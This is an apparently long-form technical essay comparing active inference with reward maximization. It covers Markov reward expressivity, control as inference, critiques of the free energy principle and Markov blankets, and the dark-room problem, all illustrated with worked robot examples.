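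The 70/30 agent violates independence. Because it prefers A to B, it should also prefer A for certain to the shuttle, which gives B instead of A with probability 0.3, yet it chooses the shuttle. A reward that depends on the robot's whole history would not produce this choice either, because its expectation is still linear in the probabilities of those histories. Such a reward could, however, produce the timetable if it were given for exactly seven visits to A in ten days.

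Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints can also violate independence, so the violation isn't unique to active inference. For example, a delivery company might want to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected fuel use under a limit. It may then prefer a lottery between a fast route that uses more fuel and a slower one that uses less to either route alone. Such goals can also violate continuity, the axiom that any outcome between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two.

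Their fifth axiom, which is new, requires that adding the same first step to two possible futures multiply the strength of preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1. This factor, the discount, can depend on the step but not on the futures. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Their main theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward represents it, together with a discount that can vary from step to step. They have also formalized this theorem in the proof checker Lean.

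Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found goals that no Markov reward captures. One of their examples, which uses abstract states, can be restated with a robot that has two tools and passes through two rooms in turn. The designer accepts only the two policies that use a different tool in each room. Suppose both earn the same return, M. Together they use each tool once in each room, and so do the two unacceptable policies, which use the same tool in both rooms. The returns of the unacceptable policies must therefore also add up to 2M, so either one of them exceeds M or both equal M. No reward can therefore make both acceptable policies optimal without making the unacceptable ones optimal too.

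Abel and colleagues found sets of acceptable policies with no matching reward in nearly all the small environments they tested. They drew 200 random sets for each environment, and most environments had four states and three actions. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They prove that even when a reward can express a goal in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them.

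Their results cover only deterministic policies, so they don't apply to the shuttle. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-tool failure to their fifth axiom and note that a richer state, such as one that records which tool the robot used last, can fix it. This remedy does not work for a violation of independence.

According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, such as a duty of justice that no amount of mercy could offset. Active inference shares this limit because G is also a single number, so it ranks every pair of plans and, as long as C contains no zeros, trades every outcome against every other. Several rewards kept separate can express more. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that every set of deterministic policies, including the one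 in the two-tool case, has some set of separate rewards that characterizes it.

### Rewards on beliefs and visit frequencies

A reward can reproduce distribution matching if it may depend on the agent's belief and not only on outcomes. When states are hidden, reinforcement learning often treats the belief as the state and sets its reward to the average reward of the possible states, weighted by their probability under the belief. This average is linear in the belief. If the designer may use any function of the belief, a reward of −KL[b‖C] for a forecast b produces the 70/30 choice. The robot has to receive this reward while it is still uncertain. Once it has arrived, it knows where it is, and the same formula gives −0.357 at A and −1.204 at B, which is the ordinary reward ln C.

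*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) uses belief-based rewards of this type to compare an agent that minimizes expected free energy with a Bayes-optimal reward maximizer. Wei shows that minimizing expected free energy approximates the Bayes-optimal policy by assigning value to information. This helps explain why the information term is useful even for earning reward, since it can make up some of the value that an agent misses when it plans with fixed sequences of actions. The approximation is imperfect because the term also assigns value to learning how a coin lands when the coin affects nothing.

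If the goal concerns how often the agent visits each state in the long run, the designer can use a reward that changes during training. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that, in general, no fixed reward on states and actions can express a goal that is a convex function of the long-run distribution of states. They turn the problem into a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps adjusting the reward, so each round is an ordinary reward problem. For a divergence from C, the reward for a state is ln(C/d), up to an added constant, where d is the share of time the agent has been spending there. An agent that has spent 90% of its time at A would earn ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 for A and ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 for B, so it would go to B more often. At 70/30 both rewards are zero.

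Reinforcement learning researchers use similar objectives for their own purposes. *Dense and Diverse Goal Coverage in Multi Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds up d − ½d² over the goal states, where d is the share of time the agent spends at each goal, so each further visit to the same goal adds less to the score. Staying at one goal forever scores 0.5. Dividing the time equally among two goals and an unrewarded state between them scores 0.56. Maximizing expected return would keep the agent at one goal, because moving between the two leaves it unrewarded a third of the time.

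### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning also has a tradition called control as inference, which treats planning as an inference problem. Levine surveyed it in a 2018 tutorial, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues compared it with active inference in a common notation in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020). In control as inference, the designer adds an artificial variable to the model that means "this step was optimal" and gives it the probability exp(r), where r is the step's reward, shifted so that it is never positive. The agent assumes that every step will be optimal and infers which actions it is likely to take.

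If the agent could also revise its beliefs about how the world works to fit this assumption, it would become risk-seeking, which is another case of optimistic inference. Levine avoids this by holding the dynamics fixed and inferring only the actions, and Millidge, Seth and colleagues do the same. If the agent has no prior preference among actions, it then maximizes expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. A related objective, reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution, is used to train language models.

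For the robot with reward ln C and no shuttle, control as inference and active inference both give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. They differ when the shuttle is added. Control as inference rewards randomness in the agent's own choices but not in the world, so it gives the shuttle a weight of exp(−0.611) = 0.54, less than the 0.7 it gives to going to A. Active inference gives the shuttle a weight of exp(0) = 1.

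Millidge, Seth and colleagues argue that control as inference and active inference differ mainly in how the goal enters the model. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds the goal as a separate variable, while active inference puts the goal into the model as a biased prior. They argue that this is why active inference agents seek information and control as inference agents explore only through random actions. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion and treats each framework as the other with a different objective.

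Authors disagree about where ambiguity appears because they expand different formulas. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues say that control as inference minimizes risk but not ambiguity. The method usually assumes that the agent sees the state, so there is no ambiguity to minimize. Millidge, Seth and colleagues find an ambiguity term in control as inference only because they extend it to hidden states. They find none in active inference because they write G as preferences plus information gain, a form in which ambiguity is present but has no term of its own.

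### Reward as a special target

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, place reward maximization and active inference in a single family. Every agent in it minimizes

KL[p(x)‖τ(x)]

where p is the distribution of inputs that the agent's behavior brings about and τ is a target. (Their full version also includes the agent's internal variables.) With the target τ ∝ exp(r), the agent maximizes reward plus the entropy of its inputs, and it boards the shuttle. To get plain reward maximization, they choose τ ∝ exp(r) × p, which contains the agent's own current distribution. The two copies of p cancel, the entropy disappears and only the expected reward is left.

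This formally makes reward maximization a special case, but the target now changes with the agent, so a reward maximizer is not trying to match a fixed distribution. The cancellation also depends on leaving the target unnormalized, which Hafner and colleagues allow. If exp(r) × p is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1, a robot certain to reach B matches its target as perfectly as one certain to reach A, and the preference for A disappears.

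*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) distinguishes "evidence" objectives, which favor outcomes that are probable under the target, from "divergence" objectives, which match the target as a whole. The shuttle table has one column illustrating each type. The paper also shows that a joint divergence of the kind Hafner and colleagues use is an upper bound on the divergence objective, so reducing it is a reasonable way to pursue a match.

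### Relabelled reward or a wider class

There is a good case that prior preferences amount to reward. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, observes that in practice they work much like an ad hoc reward function. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent formulation of active inference from optimal control. The model in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) multiplies in a factor for preferred observations, and the logarithm of such a factor is effectively a reward, although the paper states that the approach needs no explicit reward function. With hard preferences, the theorems of Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues show that the resemblance is exact, apart from ties.

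The case for a wider class rests on soft preferences. An agent that matches a distribution can rank plans in a way that no reward on outcomes reproduces, as the shuttle example shows. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that any reinforcement learning agent satisfying their physical assumptions behaves like an active inference agent with suitable implicit models. Descriptions this general are easy to construct. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that a KL divergence can describe any system that has settled down, if one takes whatever the system does as its target. One can just as easily call −G a reward on plans. Neither translation lets us predict what the agent would do if the shuttle changed its route.

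The two objectives are better compared by what a designer can specify once and keep when the environment changes. By that test, hard preferences are reward under another name, but soft preferences can express goals that a fixed reward on outcomes cannot.

It's less clear that anyone should want those goals. Suppose the shuttle drops the robot at B and it can still walk to A. When it replans, staying at B has a divergence of 1.204 and walking to A has one of 0.357, so it walks. The robot leaves B as soon as it arrives, even though it chose a 30% chance of ending up there. The independence axiom rules out this kind of reversal. A designer can remove it in this example by hardening the preferences enough, but the robot then becomes a reward maximizer.

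## Whether every lasting agent already minimizes surprise

Under the strongest version of the free energy principle, every lasting agent minimizes free energy, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that only some do. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) calls free energy minimization "a physical necessity" for anything that persists as a distinguishable entity. A reward maximizer that keeps running for years would then be minimizing surprise too, whatever its designer intended, and the two kinds of agent might differ only in how we describe them.

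### From a boundary to a belief

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, give a short version of the argument. It starts with a boundary. They divide a system and its surroundings into external, sensory, active and internal states. In a bacterium, for example, the cell's surface holds the sensory states, protein filaments just beneath it hold the active states, and the internal states lie further in. The sensory and active states together form a Markov blanket if

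p(internal, external | blanket) = p(internal | blanket) × p(external | blanket)

For someone who knows the state of the blanket, the inside then carries no further information about the outside.

Next, the argument assumes a steady state. The system keeps moving, but the probability of finding it in any given state no longer changes. Its expected motion then has two parts:

motion = −Γ × (slope of surprise) + circulation

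Here Γ is the strength of the random disturbances, and a state's surprise is calculated from its steady-state probability. The first part pushes the system toward more probable states, and the circulation moves it among equally probable ones.

Even a heated room minimizes surprise in this sense. Suppose a thermostat pulls the temperature T toward 20 degrees at a rate of −k(T − 20), while drafts of strength Γ disturb it at random. In the steady state, T has a normal distribution around 20 with variance Γ/k, so its surprise is k(T − 20)²/2Γ plus a constant. The slope of the surprise is k(T − 20)/Γ, and multiplying it by −Γ gives the thermostat's rule, −k(T − 20). The thermostat's pull therefore reduces surprise, but only because we computed the surprise from the room's own behavior. The same calculation works for a marble in a bowl of syrup.

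The last step introduces beliefs. Each blanket state corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If no two blanket states share an internal average, each average can represent one of those distributions. An observer can then interpret the interior as holding a belief about the outside and updating it as the blanket changes.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) states the result conditionally. If a system has a Markov blanket, and if one can describe it as having a generative model that it continuously updates, one can rewrite its equations, apart from the circulation, as a descent on variational free energy. The second condition already contains much of what a reader might have expected the argument to prove.

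This argument does not exclude reward maximizers. Sutton and Barto's recycling robot alternates between searching for cans and charging, and the share of time it spends on each may well stabilize. But the argument does not cover an agent that keeps growing or accumulating resources, because such an agent has no steady state.

### Gaps in the derivation

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) examines the version that Friston published in 2013. Friston defined the blanket as the sensory and active states through which all influence between internal and external states passes. The paper shows that neither this condition nor the statistical independence of internal and external states, given the blanket's state, guarantees the other. Internal and external states can remain correlated because earlier blanket states influenced both, and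 the present blanket state may not fully record those earlier ones. In one counterexample with four variables, the internal and external states never influence each other directly, but the correlation calculated from the paper's figures is still about 0.15 when the blanket's present state is known exactly.

Biehl and colleagues also found a mistake in Friston's argument about beliefs. Friston argued that the divergence between the belief that the internal states encode and the correct belief has zero slope, so it must be at its minimum and the two beliefs must be equal. But zero slope doesn't make the beliefs equal, since a divergence that is 5 everywhere also has zero slope. Biehl and colleagues prove that the divergence can be arbitrarily large, and that in general a suitable belief that depends only on the internal states need not exist.

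Friston and colleagues reply that some of these observations are correct but none defeats the principle. They concede that early formulations left out an assumption, and restrict the principle to systems that satisfy both definitions of the blanket. They also argue that the size of the divergence does not matter if it is constant, because the motion depends only on slopes, though they grant that nothing guarantees a constant divergence. A constant divergence would not change the direction in which the internal states move, but the belief they encode could still be badly wrong.

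In Friston and colleagues' newer version, the average internal state for a given blanket state encodes the belief, and the interpretation holds only on average. They compare this to the way neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. But Biehl and colleagues point out that this average depends only on the blanket, so it's unclear in what sense the interior holds the belief. Friston and colleagues deny that self-organization must minimize free energy. They say only that one can always interpret it as roughly performing approximate Bayesian inference, which is a much weaker claim than saying that minimizing free energy is physically necessary.

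Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the newer version on some of the simplest systems, with linear dynamics and weak coupling. The required conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters. If no circulation may link the different groups of states, agent and environment must interact symmetrically. Biehl and colleagues had already noticed that, under a similar restriction, a robot's camera signals would reach its controller only through the motors, and its motors would affect the world only through the camera. Friston and colleagues avoid this with a more general form that allows some of the circulation, but Aguilera and colleagues could not see how that form leads to free energy minimization.

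Their second objection applies even where the conditions hold. The derivation describes the average motion of all the trajectories that pass through a given blanket state, but an individual system's motion also depends on its history. In the symmetric case, their first approximation gives an average flow of zero, although the most likely external state keeps changing. In another example, the system spirals in toward a resting point while the average flow points away from it. In this approximation, the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

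Several replies followed. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, finds the derivations on two of the points largely correct but not fatal to the principle, and conjectures that a version based on whole paths instead of states would restore its explanatory power. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, argue that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the slopes of surprise and free energy. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that a lack of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and derive the conditions under which it does for systems with a Gaussian steady state. They expect blankets to be common in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbors, but leave it to future work to check whether realistic models meet the conditions.

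*One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a stronger result, that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as systems grow larger. These blankets are "soft", meaning they let some influence through. If almost any large system has one, having a blanket doesn't distinguish agents from other systems. Checking particular cases seems more useful. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) checks spots that reproduce in a simulated chemical system, and treats the blanket as necessary but not sufficient for the Bayesian interpretation.

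### Blankets in models and in the world

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that satisfying the blanket condition does not by itself show that a system has a real boundary. The term "Markov blanket" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. In these networks, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. Statisticians use the blanket to decide which variables they can ignore, and a different model of the same system may have a different blanket.

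Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and use "Friston blankets" for boundaries that supposedly exist in the world, such as the edge of an organism or a mind. They argue that Pearl blankets are uncontroversial but don't settle where a mind ends, and that Friston blankets could settle it only with extra metaphysical premises. The conclusion would then rest on those premises rather than on the mathematics, which is what defenders of the principle credit for it. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, challenges the distinction. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) is more critical and argues that Friston blankets would not settle where a mind ends even if we accepted them.

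Bruineberg and colleagues also distinguish inference "with" a model, where a scientist or an agent uses a model to draw conclusions, from inference "within" a model, where the physical system is supposed to be the model. An active inference robot infers with a model, since its program stores probabilities that an engineer can read and change. The recycling robot need not store any probabilities. Saying that it embodies a model of its surroundings interprets its program but doesn't change what the program computes. *A Matter of Time* (2026), whose theory of agency uses Markov blankets and active inference, also denies that having a blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

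### Whether a principle needs testing

Other critics accept the mathematics but question its usefulness. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, calls the principle an "unfalsifiable tautology", but adds that every proved theorem is one too. Some theorems are still indispensable. For example, a physicist who tries to prove the conservation of angular momentum without Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in the laws of physics to conserved quantities, will more or less prove the theorem along the way. But Byrnes has found no claim about the brain's algorithms that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it.

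Byrnes illustrates this with a thermostat. Someone who thinks about feedback control can easily work out what happens if its spring sticks, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater comes on. Byrnes bets that these questions are hard for someone who thinks of the thermostat as predicting a constant temperature. In a second example, a lizard's brain might run a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards warmth when the lizard is cold and coolness when it is hot. One can also describe the lizard as predicting a constant body temperature and acting to make that true, but Byrnes thinks this only adds confusion. Both examples appeal to the reader's intuition, and Byrnes did not test them on engineers.

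Byrnes also suggests testing any claim that the principle implies a behavior by looking for a very simple system that maintains itself without that behavior. For example, a system can keep its temperature steady without ever exploring, so the principle alone cannot imply curiosity.

In 2024, Byrnes also objected that people can want something without expecting it, and the reverse. This is a serious problem for any theory that uses one probability distribution to represent both desires and expectations. Active inference planners represent forecasts and prior preferences separately, so they can capture the difference, but calling those preferences "expectations" is then mostly a matter of terminology.

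*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) predates that addition and finds none of the earlier criticisms both valid and strong. It does call active inference "doomed" as a general theory of agency, but in the same sense as Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful.

Defenders often reply that a principle is not something one tests. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* presents the free energy principle as a reformulation of the principle of stationary action. Physicists use stationary action to derive equations of motion, then test the equations for a particular pendulum or planet. On this view, researchers should likewise test particular generative models. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston says that "as if" in this literature means mathematical equivalence. An astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating the moon as a sphere, and at a suitable scale one can describe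 the activity of neurons exactly as inference. Kirchhoff, in *Response to Karl Friston*, agrees about the scale but adds that the description is exact only under idealized conditions. Kirchhoff does not consider this a defect, and compares the description to Galileo's law that a ball rolling into a hollow climbs back to its starting height, which holds only without friction.

This is a fair defense of the conditional form of the principle. But if no experiment can count against the principle, the success of a particular model can't count in its favor, and the principle can't make any particular model more credible. We can still test whether the conditions hold, such as whether a given robot has a Markov blanket and a steady state.

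### What survives for designed agents

The argument does not show that everything that persists must minimize free energy, and Biehl and colleagues refuted the original derivation with counterexamples. The claim that things that persist minimize free energy under certain assumptions is close to a truism once enough assumptions are added.

If the claim that every lasting agent minimizes surprise is a truism, it also covers reward maximizers that meet its conditions, so it cannot distinguish them from other agents. Suppose the recycling robot spends 60% of its time searching and 40% charging, which gives searching a surprise of 0.51 and charging 0.92. Someone fits a better battery, and the shares become 90% and 10%, with surprises of 0.11 and 2.30. The robot fits its own statistics perfectly both before and after the change, while its reward function stays the same. An active inference agent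 with fixed prior preferences of 60/40 would keep those preferences after the battery change. Low surprise also doesn't imply success, since a robot stuck forever in a ditch has a surprise of zero. The two designs therefore still differ in what the designer specifies and what the agent computes.

We also can't use a truism to predict how a new machine will behave. The argument starts from systems that have already settled into a lasting pattern, so it doesn't show that a particular robot will last or try to last, or that advanced AI must become curious or seek predictable surroundings.

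If the principle is false, little changes for engineers. Biehl and colleagues say that their objections do not affect work that assumes a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start. The maze experiments and the proofs that hard preferences reproduce reward maximization don't depend on the principle either. But the derivation of expected free energy from a steady state would fail, as would any claim that physics makes active inference a more natural design than reward maximization.

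Friston and colleagues call the principle on its own "just a theoretical exercise". They think it becomes practically interesting when someone writes down a generative model and builds a system that follows it, with the designer's priors defining the steady state. An observer can always fit preferences to an agent's behavior afterwards, and critics accuse the principle's defenders of doing this to explain why surprise minimizers don't stay in dark rooms. But a designer has to choose the preferences before the agent runs.

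## The dark-room problem

The dark-room problem is that pure surprise minimizers should settle in an unchanging place, yet most animals do not. Critics conclude that something else must drive animals. For engineers, the risk is that a machine built to minimize surprise will settle in the dark, much as one trained agent came to stand still in a maze. *What do predictive coders want?* (Klein, 2018) traces the idea to the mathematician David Mumford, who in 1992 compared the cortex's perfect prediction of the world to nirvana, though he did not mean this as a criticism.

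### The argument

The target is usually predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain works by minimizing prediction error. *The Problems with Prediction* breaks the argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. Everything an agent does serves to minimize surprise.
2. Any stimulus is at least slightly surprising, so the least surprising place is one without stimuli, such as a dark and silent room.
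3. An agent that minimizes surprise will therefore look for such a room and stay there.
4. A creature that did so would starve and leave no offspring, and living things don't generally behave this way.
5. Something other than minimizing surprise must therefore drive at least some of their behavior.

A defender can reject the first premise and say that minimizing prediction error explains only some of what brains do. That defender must then explain the other mechanisms and give up explaining the whole mind by one principle. Most defenders reject the second premise instead. *The Problems with Prediction* adds that a full answer must also explain play and exploration without making the theory fit every possible behavior.

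### Two rooms

Suppose a robot can stay in a dark room, where its camera reading is always "dark", or go to a lit room, where it finds food half the time and nothing the other half. Its model includes these odds. If the robot has no preferences and only minimizes average surprise, it stays in the dark room, where average surprise is −ln 1 = 0 nats, compared with −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 nats in the lit room.

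Now give the robot prior preferences C over the three observations. Each observation shows exactly what is in the room, so there is no ambiguity, and the expected free energy of a plan is just the divergence of its predicted observations from C. If C gives 0.05 to dark, 0.60 to food and 0.35 to nothing, the scores are

dark room: ln(1/0.05) = 2.996

lit room: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.60) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.35) = 0.087

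and the robot leaves. With most of the probability on darkness, it stays.

| C(dark, food, nothing) | Dark room | Lit room | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain surprise) | 0 | 0.693 | Stay |
| 0.05, 0.60, 0.35 | 2.996 | 0.087 | Leave |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.051 | 3.016 | Stay |

If the designer varies the probability of "dark" and keeps food and nothing in the ratio 12 to 7, the robot leaves whenever "dark" has a probability below about 0.49. If the designer swapped the 0.60 and the 0.35, the scores would not change and the robot would still leave, so its leaving does not show that it wants food.

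### Expecting food and light

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, present their disagreement as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). Friston answers that the objection confuses the entropy of the sensations, which is lowest in the dark, with their average surprise under the agent's model. A creature whose model leads it to expect food and light will find a dark room very surprising. In the example, the entropy is 0 in the dark room and 0.693 in the lit one, but the average surprise under the preferences in the second row of the table is 2.996 in the dark room and 0.780 in the lit one.

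Evolution supplies the expectations. Creatures that expected to live where they could not survive have left no descendants, and a few species are adapted to caves. Friston admits that this is a tautology and compares it to the one in natural selection, where organisms exist because they are fit and count as fit because they exist. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* attributes the whole problem to a misunderstanding of the word "surprise". The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated the objection in a recent book, and the book review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* gave the same answer, that surprise depends on the organism's model.

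The reply gets the agent out of the room, but it relies on a second sense of "expect". Someone who lies in the dark long enough will get hungry, and as Klein points out, this hunger is easy to predict. It grows steadily, without surprise, until the person dies. A correct forecast of hunger therefore gives no reason to eat. The agent needs a distribution that makes hunger improbable even when the forecast makes it nearly certain. If the robot revised C as it would an ordinary forecast, a long enough stay in the dark would raise the probability of "dark" above 0.49, and the robot would then have no reason to leave.

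*Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* distinguishes agents with preferences from those without. An agent at the minimum of free energy has beliefs that fit its surroundings, and if it has preferences, its surroundings also suit them. The paper concludes that preferences solve the dark-room problem for humans, although an animal with different preferences, such as a bat, might stay in the room.

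### Leaving in order to learn

Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent has to minimize prediction error over the long run. Leaving the dark room increases error at first, but what the agent learns outside helps it predict better later. They formalize this with the information-gain term of expected free energy.

Information gain does draw the robot out of the dark room in the two-room example, but only for a while. If C gives the three observations equal probability, the dark room scores ln 3 = 1.099 and the lit room scores 1.099 − 0.693 = 0.405, so the robot chooses the lit room for its lower score. But suppose the food is either there permanently or not at all. After one visit the robot knows which, so there is no more information to gain and both rooms score 1.099, which leaves the robot no reason to stay out of the dark room.

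A longer horizon doesn't help by itself either. A hundred steps in a room that is certain to be dark have a total surprise of zero, which no plan can improve on. The reply therefore depends on the information-gain term. Seth and colleagues write that this term arises naturally from the mathematics and is not added ad hoc. But three of the four authors, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had argued a few months earlier in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that extending free energy into the future does not by itself produce curiosity.

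Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), object that Seth and colleagues never specify how long the long run is. It could be a day, a lifetime or the history of a species, so the reply can accommodate almost any result. People also do things that teach them little, such as rereading a poem they love, or that come too late to be useful, such as the trip a terminally ill patient has always wanted to take. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but they put more weight on cases such as eye movements, where models of this kind make specific predictions.

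### Accurate models and separate modules

Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, use a simulated agent to argue that the paradox comes mainly from an old assumption in cognitive science that agents should have accurate models of the world. If accuracy is the standard, a dark room is ideal because no environment is easier to model. But an active inference agent's model serves a purpose other than accuracy. The mobile thermostat of Buckley and colleagues, for instance, moves only because its expectation is wrong.

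A companion paper, *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference* (2019), criticizes the related habit of treating perception and action as separate modules. Control engineers have a good reason for this habit. The separation principle shows that, for certain systems, they can design the state estimator and the controller independently and lose nothing when they combine them. The paper simulates an agent built this way and shows its limitations when it is subject to outside forces it does not model. Together, the two papers suggest that the dark room looks attractive because we judge perception only by its accuracy and forget that it serves action.

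But separate modules don't make an agent stay in the dark room. A heating system has an accurate thermometer and a separate controller, and it keeps the house warm because someone has set a target. Merging the two would not supply a missing target, and an agent with a single, heavily biased model will still stay in the dark if the bias favors darkness. Most active inference planners, including the robot in the example, keep forecasts and preferences separate, and they leave the room when given suitable preferences. Baltieri and Buckley offer a plausible explanation of why accuracy came to look like the goal, but we still need to know what the goal should be and where it comes from.

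### Optimistic expectations

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, ask why a prediction should lead to action at all. Suppose a thirsty person predicts drinking a glass of water. Until that happens there is a prediction error, which the person can remove by finding water or by giving up the prediction. Giving up the prediction is usually easier. People go without water when it is unsafe, during a religious fast or on hunger strike, so the reason they normally drink instead cannot be that "I drink when I'm thirsty" is a prediction no evidence can shift. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of whatever people do.

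Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, reply that some predictions have an optimistic bias, and that the confidence, or precision, attached to them determines whether contrary evidence changes them. The body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, so the animal keeps looking for food. More flexible expectations can change from goals into beliefs, as when a child who expects to be brilliant at mathematics revises that expectation after finding otherwise. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have more precision than those about the body. Agents learn many of these precisions from habit and from other people.

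Sun and Firestone respond by adding a drip with the right electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs to the dark room, and they call the result the "Homeostatic Room". It satisfies every expectation about the body, yet few people would stay there. A defender can add optimistic expectations, such as seeing friends and going on hikes, but Sun and Firestone object that we call an expectation optimistic only because the person wants what it predicts. For an ascetic, an optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation. If "optimistic" means "in line with desire", the defender's reply reintroduces the desires that predictive processing was supposed to replace.

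Some defenders of the free energy principle dislike the term too. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* points out that an agent that seeks dark rooms would also be "optimistic" in this sense, because it expects to end up in its characteristic states.

Pessimistic predictions cause more trouble for prediction-error minimization. In an example from Sun and Firestone, someone going out for the evening expects to drink too much, so they ask friends to keep watch. If agents act to fulfil their predictions, this person should drink more, and the friends, who now expect it too, should help make it happen. Likewise, investors who expect a stock-market crash don't try to cause one.

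An active inference planner can handle the evening out. Its forecast gives heavy drinking a high probability and C gives it a low one, so the planner prefers plans that make heavy drinking less likely, such as taking less cash. But C then functions as a desire, which is a problem for a theory of the mind that was meant to need only predictions. Klein's (2020) *Predictive Processing*, a short note on the exchange, describes the theory's toolkit as containing "no desires, no drives, no reward signals". An engineer with no such theory to defend can easily accept C as a desire.

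### When an expectation can explain anything

Sun and Firestone compare the debate to one from the 1950s. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that reinforcement explains behavior, and the linguist Noam Chomsky listed things people do that nobody rewards, such as talking to themselves or imitating the noise of a car. Skinner answered that people reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that if people play whatever music they play because it is reinforcing, the word "reinforcing" no longer explains anything. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Either people do not make such predictions, or the theorist can supply one for any behavior.

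Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that ordinary psychology is just as circular when it explains charity by a desire to be charitable. They also maintain that their account is testable because, once someone specifies an organism and its niche, and thereby its initial expectations, the rest of its behavior must follow from minimizing long-term prediction error.

That would be a proper test if researchers fixed the expectations before seeing the behavior, but it would mostly test those expectations. In the two-room example, the robot that leaves and the robot that stays both minimize the same divergence. They differ only in C, so C explains why one of them left. Likewise, saying that a robot maximizes reward explains very little about it until someone states the reward.

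Klein is more critical of predictive coding as a theory of the brain, arguing that attempts to solve the problem within it are either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable. On Klein's account, the free energy principle avoids these faults only by becoming an idealized model that is literally false. Klein's later note illustrates the computational difficulty with an elephant in the living room. If the brain's higher levels receive only a signal that their guess was wrong, they may need many guesses to arrive at "elephant", and an animal with a lion approaching doesn't have time for many guesses. If the error signal is detailed enough to identify the elephant at once, the brain might as well have sent the original information. Klein adds that a model can capture the resulting behavior exactly without identifying the mechanism.

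### Choosing the preferences

Someone building a robot has to choose C, because minimizing surprise leaves it open, and a poor choice produces poor behavior. Whether C is "really" a desire matters little to the builder. In the 2012 conversation, Thornton imagines four robots that film football matches. All four minimize surprise, and each sees a pink patch in the corner of its picture.

- MIN1 assumes that light falling on solid objects determines the pixels. It finds the patch mildly surprising and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view of its edge.
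- MIN2 goes by the statistics of the image alone. To MIN2 a picture full of blobs is perfectly ordinary, so it does nothing.
- MIN3 expects neighboring pixels to differ. It wanders around the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room.
- MIN4 understands the scene much as a person would. It recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

Friston replies that one of the possible robots will have the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Evolution may do something like this over many generations. But a designer who wants good football footage would judge the robots by their footage. Low surprise is a poor guide to footage quality, since MIN2 registers very little surprise and films nothing useful.

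The numbers in C can also be wrong in less obvious ways. Suppose the designer of the two-room robot wants it to look for food, and especially not to come back with nothing. The designer sets C to 0.30 for dark, 0.69 for food and 0.01 for nothing. Food is by far the most preferred observation, but the very low value for nothing raises the lit room's score to 1.795. The dark room scores only 1.204, so the robot stays there and never eats.

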